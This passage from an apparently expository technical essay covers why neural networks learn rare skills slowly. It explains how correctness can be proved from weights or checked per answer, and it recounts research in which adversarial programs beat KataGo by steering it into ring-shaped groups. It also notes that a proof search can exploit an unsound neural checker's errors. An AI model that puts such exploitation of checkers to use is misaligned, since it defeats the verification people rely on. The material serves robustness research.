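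Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern when every step used the whole training set. The slow progress therefore can't be due only to small random batches, which often contain no rare cases.

A tail-weighted loss shortens the delay. Once the error on ordinary nights is small, a tail fraction of 1% gives frost a weight of 0.1, as in the heater example, and the network needs about 44 steps instead of 4,600.

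### Frequency, smoothness and singular values

Networks may also learn one thing before another for reasons other than how often each occurs. They tend to fit smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. Researchers often call this learning low frequencies first, but "frequency" here means how quickly the function varies with its input. For example, if a greenhouse needs steadily more heat as the weather gets colder, with small ripples around that trend, a network will probably fit the trend before the ripples, even if every temperature is equally common.

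Difficulty also affects the order of learning. In the synthetic tasks of *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), networks improved on easier levels before harder ones, even when all levels were equally common.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli described in 2014 how networks with several layers but no nonlinearities learn patterns in order of their singular values, from largest to smallest. A singular value measures how strongly a pattern links inputs to outputs across the whole dataset, so it depends on both how often the inputs occur and how many kinds of input share the pattern. Suppose ten kinds of input each make up 1% of examples and require the same output, while another kind makes up 3% and requires an unrelated output of the same size. If all the inputs are unrelated and of unit length, the shared pattern has a singular value of 0.01 × √10, or about 0.032, and the other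 has 0.03. A network that starts from small weights therefore begins to learn the ten rarer kinds first.

### From power-law frequencies to a power-law loss

A model's average loss usually falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as its size or training data increases, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) explains both facts by assuming that networks learn discrete units, or quanta, such as a fact or an algorithm. It also assumes that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used quanta first. The k-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and learning it lowers the loss by a fixed amount on the cases that use it.

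After the network has learned n quanta, the excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the rest:

Σ 1/k^(α+1), summed over all k > n, ≈ 1/(αn^α)

The average loss is thus a power law in n, even though each quantum arrives in a single jump. To relate n to the training budget, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes the same number of parameters and the same number of examples, and that the number of training steps it takes is proportional to 1/p. Each budget then implies a lowest frequency that the network learns:

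| Budget | Lowest frequency learned, proportional to | Excess loss, proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 1/N^(α+1) | 1/N^α |
| Distinct examples, D | 1/D | 1/D^(α/(α+1)) |
| Training steps, S | 1/S | 1/S^(α/(α+1)) |

If α is 0.4, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the cut-off 25-fold but divides the excess loss by only 2.5. A tenfold increase in examples lowers the cut-off tenfold and divides the excess loss by 1.9. These figures apply when the quantity being increased is the one limiting performance. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so a larger model may gain little without more distinct text.

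### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 random task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must report whether the number of 1s among three particular task bits is odd or even. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about a third of the data. The rarest is about 6,000 times less common, so it appears about once per batch of 20,000 examples.

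The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps. On each subtask, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss declined smoothly. Networks with more neurons or more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, though the results for network size were noisier.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the timing of these drops from a simpler model. Each skill has two parameters, and their product is the skill's strength, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). If the initial strength is s₀, then under plain gradient descent with a small step size η

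strength = 1 / (1 + (1/s₀ − 1) × e^(−2ηpt))

Each parameter's growth depends on the size of the other, so learning is slow at first and then accelerates. Frequency p and time t appear only as the product pt, so a skill 100 times rarer follows the same curve 100 times more slowly.

Nam and colleagues calibrated their model on a network trained on a single skill, and it then predicted when a network with five skills would learn each one. The calibration implied that a network needs about 800 examples of a skill, so a skill that occurs once in 10,000 cases takes about 8 million examples in total. Real networks learned even less than predicted from very few examples of a skill, and they suspect this is because the network treats such examples as noise in the more common skills. In a transformer, the time at which a skill emerged was also inversely proportional to its frequency. The order was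 not strict, however, because when neurons were scarce, some networks used them for a rarer skill and failed to learn a more common one.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, and found that the loss on most words fell at several sizes instead of at just one. They suggest that most predictions depend on many quanta.

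A power law in the average loss is also poor evidence for frequency-ordered learning, because it can have other causes. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) trained a toy model whose loss fell as one over the cube root of training time, whether or not the data contained a power law. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), nobody has firmly established the connection between idealised models with power-law data and the training of real language models.

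### Optimisers that reduce the delay

Developers usually train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If each skill has its own parameter, the skill's frequency p scales both the gradient and the divisor, so it cancels out. Kunstner and colleagues analysed a simplified version called sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. For a simple classifier with a separate input for each class, they proved that the loss on a class falls with training time t like 1/(pt) under gradient descent, but exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that doesn't depend on p.

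In their main experiment, they trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and sorted the words to be predicted into groups by frequency, each with about 10% of the data. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on every group. They then built an image dataset in which half the examples came from ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and the other half from about 10,000 classes of five images each. Adam improved on the rare half, while plain gradient descent barely did. These results are mainly about training loss, but for GPT-2 the pattern was similar on text outside the training set.

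The cancellation can fail when skills share parameters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, simulated two skills that both depended on the same 1,000 parameters. When one skill is much more common, its gradient determines nearly all the signs, so sign descent ignores the rare skill until the network has almost finished learning the common one. The rare skill then takes about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it is. Under plain gradient descent, the rare skill's learning time grew roughly as 1/p, and Adam's results lay between the two.

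Liu and colleagues call this one-after-another pattern the domino effect. In its ideal form, the time to learn the n-th most common skill is proportional to n rather than to 1/p, where p is the skill's frequency. If frequencies fall as 1/n², a network trained long enough to learn 100 skills this way would learn only ten under the 1/p rule. On multitask sparse parity, networks trained with the best Adam settings fell between these two predictions.

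*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studies a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. As the vocabulary grows, sign descent scales better than gradient descent if the frequency of the k-th most common word falls no faster than 1/k, but worse if it falls faster.

Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole matrices of parameters, splitting the gradient into patterns, as in the singular-value analysis above, and giving them all the same strength. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear memory that stores facts with unrelated inputs and outputs. Suppose the memory has to learn 10,000 facts, and 20% of them make up 80% of the data, so each common fact occurs 16 times as often as each rare one. If a single large step of gradient descent raises the probability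 of the right answer to 99% for the common facts, the paper's formula gives 0.02% for the rare ones, compared with 0.01% for guessing. A single step of Muon brings both groups to about 99%. Adam can learn the two groups about equally well or very unequally, depending on how the network represents the facts.

Wang and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter language model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies followed a power law. With every optimiser, the model soon reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most common people. On the rarest, Muon did substantially better than Adam, which did better than stochastic gradient descent. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) studies Muon's benefits on a task where all facts are equally common, so not all of Muon's advantage comes from handling rare cases.

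Developers can also change the loss. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 10,000 steps and, early in training, weighted each word by its loss, which gives rare skills more influence. Doing this for the first 2,000 steps helped most, and continuing longer reduced the benefit or even slowed training. They suspect this is because some words are unpredictable, so the loss on them stays high whatever the network learns. A tail-weighted success condition has the same weakness because it also emphasizes high losses, including those that training can't reduce.

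### Thresholds set by capacity

A better optimiser cannot give a network more capacity. In the data-mixing experiments described earlier, Gu, Lyu and colleagues found that a 70-million-parameter model hardly learned the invented biographies below a threshold share of its training text. If rarity only slowed learning, halving the biographies' share would double the training steps needed. This roughly held at shares above 40%, but below that the steps needed grew much faster as the share fell. At a 25% share, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps to reach 40% accuracy as a power law fitted to larger shares predicted.

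With the biographies' share held constant, accuracy also stayed near zero as the models grew until they passed a critical size, then rose quickly to more than 60%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on data that included 1.28 million biographies recalled almost none of them at a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share. Gu, Lyu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they replaced the biographies with exercises on calculating the slope between two points, so the effect isn't limited to memorised facts.

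The cut-off depends on how often each fact occurs as well as on how much text the dataset supplies. The researchers supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with compressed entries that listed only a name, birth date and occupation. The biographies' total share of the text stayed the same, but each fact occurred more often, and the model learned up to 20 times as many facts.

They also tested published models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text. The minimum popularity at which models reliably recalled a fact generally fell as a power of model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a similar result for the BLOOM family, in which accuracy on rare facts rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size.

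Further training may not help, even while the average loss keeps falling. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training existing language models on documents with updated facts. The models made small, short-lived gains on rarely mentioned entities, and there were several that no model learned. In one run of 100 passes over the documents, a one-billion-parameter model's recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its loss on the text never rose.

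*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied a skill more complex than recalling a fact. It followed four OLMo-2 models through training on ordinary text, which contains few examples of comparing two entities. All four relied first on shortcuts based on frequency, then on shortcuts based on position. The 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare correctly. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to do so after about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the 32-billion-parameter model learned earlier.

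A necessity claim about trained networks therefore has to specify the training algorithm, model size and dataset. One such claim would be that any network trained on average loss under those conditions has every skill with frequency above p*. A theorem that requires structure for all disturbances would then apply only to disturbances with frequency above p*. A larger model could have a lower p* and so handle rarer disturbances than a smaller one. A claim of this form is exact only in the solvable models, because the boundary is blurred in real networks. It also does not establish that a learned skill is correct on every input.

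### Rare skills that share parts with common ones

The calculations above mostly treat skills as independent, but a network can build one skill from parts of others. Liu and colleagues tested this with three parity tasks that all had the same frequency. The first used input bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four. The network learned the third task immediately after the first two, whose answers together determine the third answer. When the third task used bits 5 to 8 instead, the network took much longer to learn it, although it was equally common and still used four bits.

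When skills depend on one another, a network can learn rare skills before common ones. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the most common skill depended on a less common one, which depended on the rarest. The model learned the rarest first and the most common last.

Language models show a similar pattern. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerge in an order that is consistent across models and reflects which skills are built from others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers trained a language model to give the identifiers of medical terms. The model learned a term 2.7 times as fast if it already had some latent knowledge of it. Two measures of how often a term or its identifier appears in existing sources also predicted faster learning, but less strongly.

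Necessity therefore depends on how often training uses a structure, which can be much more often than the disturbance in a theorem occurs. Suppose a network controls the greenhouse's two burners, and a tender crop needs the second burner on one ordinary night in ten. The network then learns to light that burner faster than it would from frosts alone, which come one night in 1,000. Only the link from the frost sensor to the burner depends on the frosts. If the network never learns that link, it has the required structure but doesn't use it in a frost.

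Sharing parameters can also make a rare skill worse. When Liu and colleagues simulated up to 100 skills with ten parameters, some skills ended up worse than random guessing, because improving the common skills moved the shared parameters in the wrong direction for the rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes a related effect in its review of earlier work on language models, where common knowledge can suppress the recall of related but rarer facts.

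## Experiments on whether trained networks are correct on every input

A network that has learned a skill may still get some inputs wrong. Training on average loss can produce a network that is right on every input if the simplest mechanism that fits the common cases is also a correct algorithm. Small transformers trained on modular addition come very close to being right on every input. On an even simpler memory task, transformers are almost always right on ordinary inputs but make scattered errors on rare ones. Testing can prove that a network is always right only if it covers every input. Otherwise someone has to prove correctness from the network's weights or check each answer separately.

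### Modular addition

In addition modulo 113, the count starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right but still failed on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%.

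Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. In these experiments, it required a penalty on large parameters, which is a form of regularisation. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built a general mechanism alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only when the penalty removed the memorised answers.

The mechanism treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w_k × a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two input angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives each possible answer c the score

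score(c) = Σ α_k × cos(w_k(a + b − c)), summed over a few key frequencies k

where each α_k is a positive weight. The network with the highest score at c outputs c. In the main network the key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the output. With these five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59. This gap is the same for all 12,769 pairs because the score depends only on a + b − c. A network that followed the formula exactly would therefore be right on every pair, including those missing from training.

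The formula explains 95% of the variation in the real network's scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's values lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

### How exact and uniform the solution is

Some networks use a method that works less well on some inputs than on others. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the algorithm above the clock and describes an alternative, the pizza, in which the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. If the points are nearly opposite, their average lies close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Each cosine in the score is therefore multiplied by |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. With a modulus of 59, this factor is 0.027 for 118 of the 3,481 pairs at any one frequency. Networks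 often run several imperfect copies of the pizza at once, and a pair that is hard at one frequency is usually easier at another.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues reported a second correction in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Most neurons in their networks also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds to the correct answer's score exactly when the two points are nearly opposite. In their main network, the pizza formula fit the scores with an R² of 0.86, while the more uniform clock formula fit them with an R² of 0.98.

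They trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, long enough to reach 100% accuracy on all 3,481 pairs. The networks' structure varied more than their accuracy. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those, the input and output angles also matched the theory closely at every key frequency.

It is therefore unclear how much structure correct addition requires. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the apparently different solutions all implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training doesn't force every detail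 of the Fourier solution, because a single neuron trained on this task need not settle on one frequency.

A finite network's approximation errors must also be smaller than the gap between the scores of the best two answers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer network with cosine weights and random phases gives the correct sum with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. For networks of ordinary size, every pair of inputs still has to be checked.

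Modular addition is a favourable test because all pairs are equally common and one rule covers them all. If an unseen pair were an exception to that rule, a network could not learn this from the training pairs.

### Flip-flop errors

A flip-flop is a memory that holds a single bit. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) turns it into a task for language models. Each sequence has 256 instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" leaves the memory unchanged, and "read" must return the last bit stored. For example, after "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0", a read must return 1. Many algorithms need this kind of memory, including long addition, which must track carried digits.

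In the training sequences, 80% of instructions were "ignore" and 10% each were "write" and "read". The transformers could appear perfect on new sequences of this kind. The researchers then tested them on sequences where rare patterns were common, using sparse sequences with 98% "ignore" instructions and dense sequences with 10%. The training distribution can produce any of these sequences, but it rarely does. For example, a run of 100 instructions has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of containing no "write" in training, but a 37% chance in the sparse test.

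The transformers made scattered errors on both sparse and dense sequences. The error rate varied widely between random seeds, and even within one training run. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it was trained on one-twentieth as many examples.

Even a two-layer transformer can represent a correct solution, so the errors arise because training doesn't find one. An LSTM carries the bit forward one instruction at a time. To keep it through 100 "ignore" instructions, it only has to repeat a step that is very common in training. A transformer instead attends to the whole sequence and has to pick out the last "write".

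Its attention mechanism does this by giving each earlier position a score and then a weight proportional to the exponential of that score. If the correct position scores 5 more than every other, it gets 86% of the weight when there are 25 other positions, but only 37% when there are 250. Liu and colleagues cut the errors by about a factor of ten with training that encouraged more concentrated attention. Some errors remained, partly because concentrated attention can fall on the wrong "write". The dilution of weight over long distances also doesn't explain the errors on dense sequences, where the last "write" is usually close.

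Adding rare sequences to the training data reduced errors the most. When the researchers trained on an equal mixture of sequences with 10%, 90% and 98% "ignore" instructions, they detected no errors in 6 of 25 runs and far fewer errors than before in the others. More data of the original kind, longer training and larger networks helped much less. Across the 10,625 transformers they trained, no other change reliably eliminated the errors. This method resembles a tail-weighted condition, but the researchers had to know which sequences to add.

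### Inputs longer than any in training

An input longer than every training example has probability zero under the training distribution, so average loss doesn't directly depend on how a network handles it. Networks sometimes handle such inputs correctly anyway. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) links success to RASP-L, a programming language for computations that suit transformers. Networks tended to generalise to longer inputs when the task had a short RASP-L program, and tended to fail otherwise. For example, networks trained to count on sequences with a maximum length of at least 60 items were nearly perfect on sequences of 150.

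In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that generalisation is possible for a large family of problems. Their theory also predicted success and failure across a range of algorithmic and formal-language tasks. Such theories describe an idealised learner. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), for example, assumes that the learner has every example up to some length and fits them all perfectly. This amounts to a worst-case condition on short inputs, from which the theory derives correctness on long ones.

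In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) got transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training by choosing a suitable data format and position encoding. But the results varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Two networks with the same architecture and training data can therefore differ in whether they have learned addition in general or only up to a certain length.

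Changing the architecture can remove some of this fragility. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) identifies three ways ordinary attention fails as inputs grow. Its weight spreads over more candidates, the differences between their scores become too small to detect, and errors build up when the network repeats a step many times. Mohsenvand's alternative keeps only the best-scoring candidates and the number of ties, makes its comparisons inside the layer, and passes on the results as yes-or-no bits.

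In one test, networks had to find the highest-priority item in a set. Networks trained on sets of at most 16 items were right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384, for all ten random seeds. The accuracy of a version trained with soft counting fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand replaced the soft count with an exact one and left the weights unchanged, accuracy returned to at least 99.96%. The network had therefore learned the right comparisons, and the errors came from how the soft count combined their results.

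This architecture also fails when the training data contain too few of the difficult cases. In one task, the network had to find groups of points in a directed graph that can all reach one another. Small training graphs rarely contain groups with many entry points from outside. A network trained on the standard graphs got only 56% of groups with at least five entry points entirely right. Mohsenvand then changed small graphs one link at a time and kept those on which several saved networks gave different answers. Adding these graphs to the training data raised the figure to 88%. This method finds missing cases without anyone having to specify them in advance, but only if they occur in small graphs and the networks give different answers on them.

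### Exhaustive checks and random samples

A researcher can determine whether a network is correct on modular addition by running it on every pair, without any theory of how it works. For larger input spaces, this soon requires too much computation. The flip-flop task has about 10¹⁷⁸ valid sequences of the length used in the experiments, so nobody could test them all.

A random sample can only put an upper limit on a network's error rate. Each flip-flop evaluation covered more than 300,000 predictions. If the predictions were independent and none were wrong, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 100,000. The network could still make an error every time it sees a pattern that the test almost never produces.

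### Proofs from a network's weights

A proof can use facts about a network's weights to cover every input without running the network on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to check them all for comparison.

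The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%, or about 13,000 wrong sequences per network. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention when it appears with three copies of the next one down. The copying step is also unreliable for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000, so it barely affects the average loss.

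Each proof uses the weights to calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The longest proof runs the network on every sequence. A shorter one uses the fact that, for this architecture, if the network is correct on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on a related sequence with four. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler descriptions, such as "attention depends only on the size of the number", and assume the worst case for whatever the descriptions leave out.

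| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use simpler descriptions of the parts | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seem to both require and provide more understanding of how the network works. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter when the simple description matched the network more closely. But each part of a network contains small, unexplained irregularities. A short proof has to allow for the most damaging combination of these, even if they tend to cancel out. When a network has several parts, the guaranteed accuracy can fall to nearly zero even if the network almost never makes a mistake.

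Yip and colleagues ran into the same problem with modular addition. They showed that one layer of the network approximates an integral by adding up one rectangle per neuron. The actual error was 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size, but the upper bound they could prove quickly for all inputs was 48% to 70%.

For the largest-of-four task, an average-accuracy guarantee would have to exceed 99.999994% to rule out every error. Mohsenvand reached full correctness for some networks with a design that leaves little noise to bound. Because the layers pass on only bits, each trained layer is equivalent to a finite table, and two finite checks on the table can establish that it is correct for inputs of every size.

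Mohsenvand applied these checks to networks that decide whether one person is another's ancestor, given a list of statements about parents. The networks were trained on lists of at most 16 statements. All 23 that learned the task passed the checks, so they are right on lists of any length. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, also verified the proof for nine of them. The proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor and that the input bits are correct. A separate language model supplies information for those bits, and its accuracy has been tested only on a sample of sentences. The largest model tested was correct on 24,190 of 24,192 sentences.

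The checks also rejected all five networks that had failed to learn. One of them had answered correctly on all 3,000 random test lists when Mohsenvand let it run until its state stopped changing. But in actual use the network has to answer within a limited number of steps, and under that limit it was wrong on chains of four or more statements. The proof had to cover the network's answers under that limit.

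### Checking each answer instead of the network

A system can avoid giving wrong answers even if nobody can prove its network correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train networks to give a proof with each answer, and a separate program checks the proof. The guarantee has two parts:

Soundness: for every question, every wrong answer and every possible prover, P(the checker accepts) ≤ s

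Verifiability: for a question drawn from the distribution μ, P(the checker accepts the network's answer) ≥ β

Soundness is a worst-case condition on the checker, and a person can prove it by analysing the checker's code. Verifiability is an average-case condition on the network. Together they imply that the network is right with probability at least β − s on questions from μ. The checker also gives a user evidence about each answer, because it will probably reject a wrong one.

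Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. A proof that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6 consists of two integers, such as −1 and 3, for which (−1 × 48) + (3 × 18) = 6. The checker confirms this sum and that 6 divides both inputs. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must also divide the sum, so none can be larger than 6. Wrong answers have no valid proof, so the soundness error s is zero. For example, 3 divides both inputs, but no two integers give a sum of 3, because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

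They trained small transformers on pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With the last network, a user could accept 96.0% of answers with certainty. The checker would reject the other 4.0%, about two-thirds of which were correct but lacked a valid proof. The network trained only on answers was right more often, but a user could not tell which 0.2% of its answers were wrong.

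The guarantee depends on the checker being sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof, and a second neural network generally isn't. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), two language models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, judged proofs written by themselves and each other with 81% to 92% accuracy. These figures are also averages, and a system that searches for a proof the checker will accept can exploit the checker's errors. If a checker had an independent 10% chance of accepting each false proof, it would accept at least one of 20 false proofs 88% of the time.

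When an AI system writes a mathematical proof, Lean is the sound checker. Its guarantee applies to the accepted proof, not to the system's next attempt. For Mohsenvand's nine networks, Lean checked a statement about a network's behaviour on every input, so the guarantee does cover the network.

Soundness alone requires no particular structure in the network that proposes answers. A network that guessed at random would also never have a wrong divisor accepted by the checker, though it would seldom have a right one accepted either. The checker's arithmetic is the structure that ensures correctness. A similar checker for the greenhouse would have to establish at dusk that a proposed heater setting would save the crop that night, so it would need its own correct model of how the weather affects the crop, including in a frost.

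## Rare failures in AI systems in use

Most AI systems in use have neither a proof that covers every input nor a sound checker for each answer, and some perform much worse in rare situations. Go programs that play far above human level lost most of their games to opponents that steered them into an unusual kind of position. Retraining fixed most of the known errors, but new opponents kept finding similar ones. Language models are also less accurate on facts that few documents mention.

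### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

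Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to human amateurs.

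The adversary wins because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring.

KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary games. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. Most people in the Go world had expected him to lose even with that advantage, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). By contrast, a Go expert on Wang's team who had studied the adversary's games beat an earlier KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

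Self-play amounts to an average-case condition over the games a program plays against itself, and rings are rare in those games. If a ring decides one self-play game in 10,000, misjudging every ring affects only 0.01% of results. An opponent that can bring about a ring in nearly every game makes rings almost 10,000 times as common. A tail-weighted condition would cap that increase at a factor of 1/τ, but an opponent is not bound by that limit. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, as Wang and colleagues point out. KataGo's training had not reached such a strategy.

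### How far retraining repaired the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against an updated version with a small amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives results from both teams. In every row after the first, the adversary had extra training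 against the version it faced.

| Version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. The 2022 version lost 82% of games even with a million visits, so the later versions were harder to beat. But all of them often lost to rings, which differed in size and in the stones inside them. Human players find these differences minor and the variants about equally hard to defend against.

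The nine-round version rarely lost to adversaries from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did help when combined with enough search. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but extra search helped KataGo more against this adversary than against the ring adversaries.

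A different network design can also help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two small networks trained on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary's success rate was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, so their result shows resistance only to a known opponent, which KataGo's retraining had also achieved.

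In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He considers the underlying problem unsolved because rings can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for the training examples to cover them all.

KataGo has continued to improve on average. Its self-play switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and the strongest network listed on the project's training page is a transformer. The ratings there come from about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks. If rings are as rare in those games as in self-play, fixing this weakness would have almost no effect on a network's rating.

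### Finding the missing structure

One loss from a winning position proves that a program doesn't succeed everywhere, but doesn't show what structure the program lacks. Wu suggests that the network relies on a rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule fails for rings, where two apparently false eyes can keep a group alive.

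A comment on the post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes two ways a network could overrate the safety of a ring of stones, either of which could lose the same game. The network might pass a partial count of eyes around the ring and count the same eye several times, or it might do this with liberties, the empty points next to the group. The comment favours the first explanation because groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training data, whatever surrounds them, so overcounting eyes would make the network predict with certainty that the group is safe. A group with many liberties can still die if the stones around it are themselves safe.

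Experiments can narrow down the explanations. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring. The activity differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26 but not in the layer before. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This indicates where the network treats rings differently, but not what it computes there. The transformer also lost games, so the use of convolutional networks is unlikely to be the only cause.

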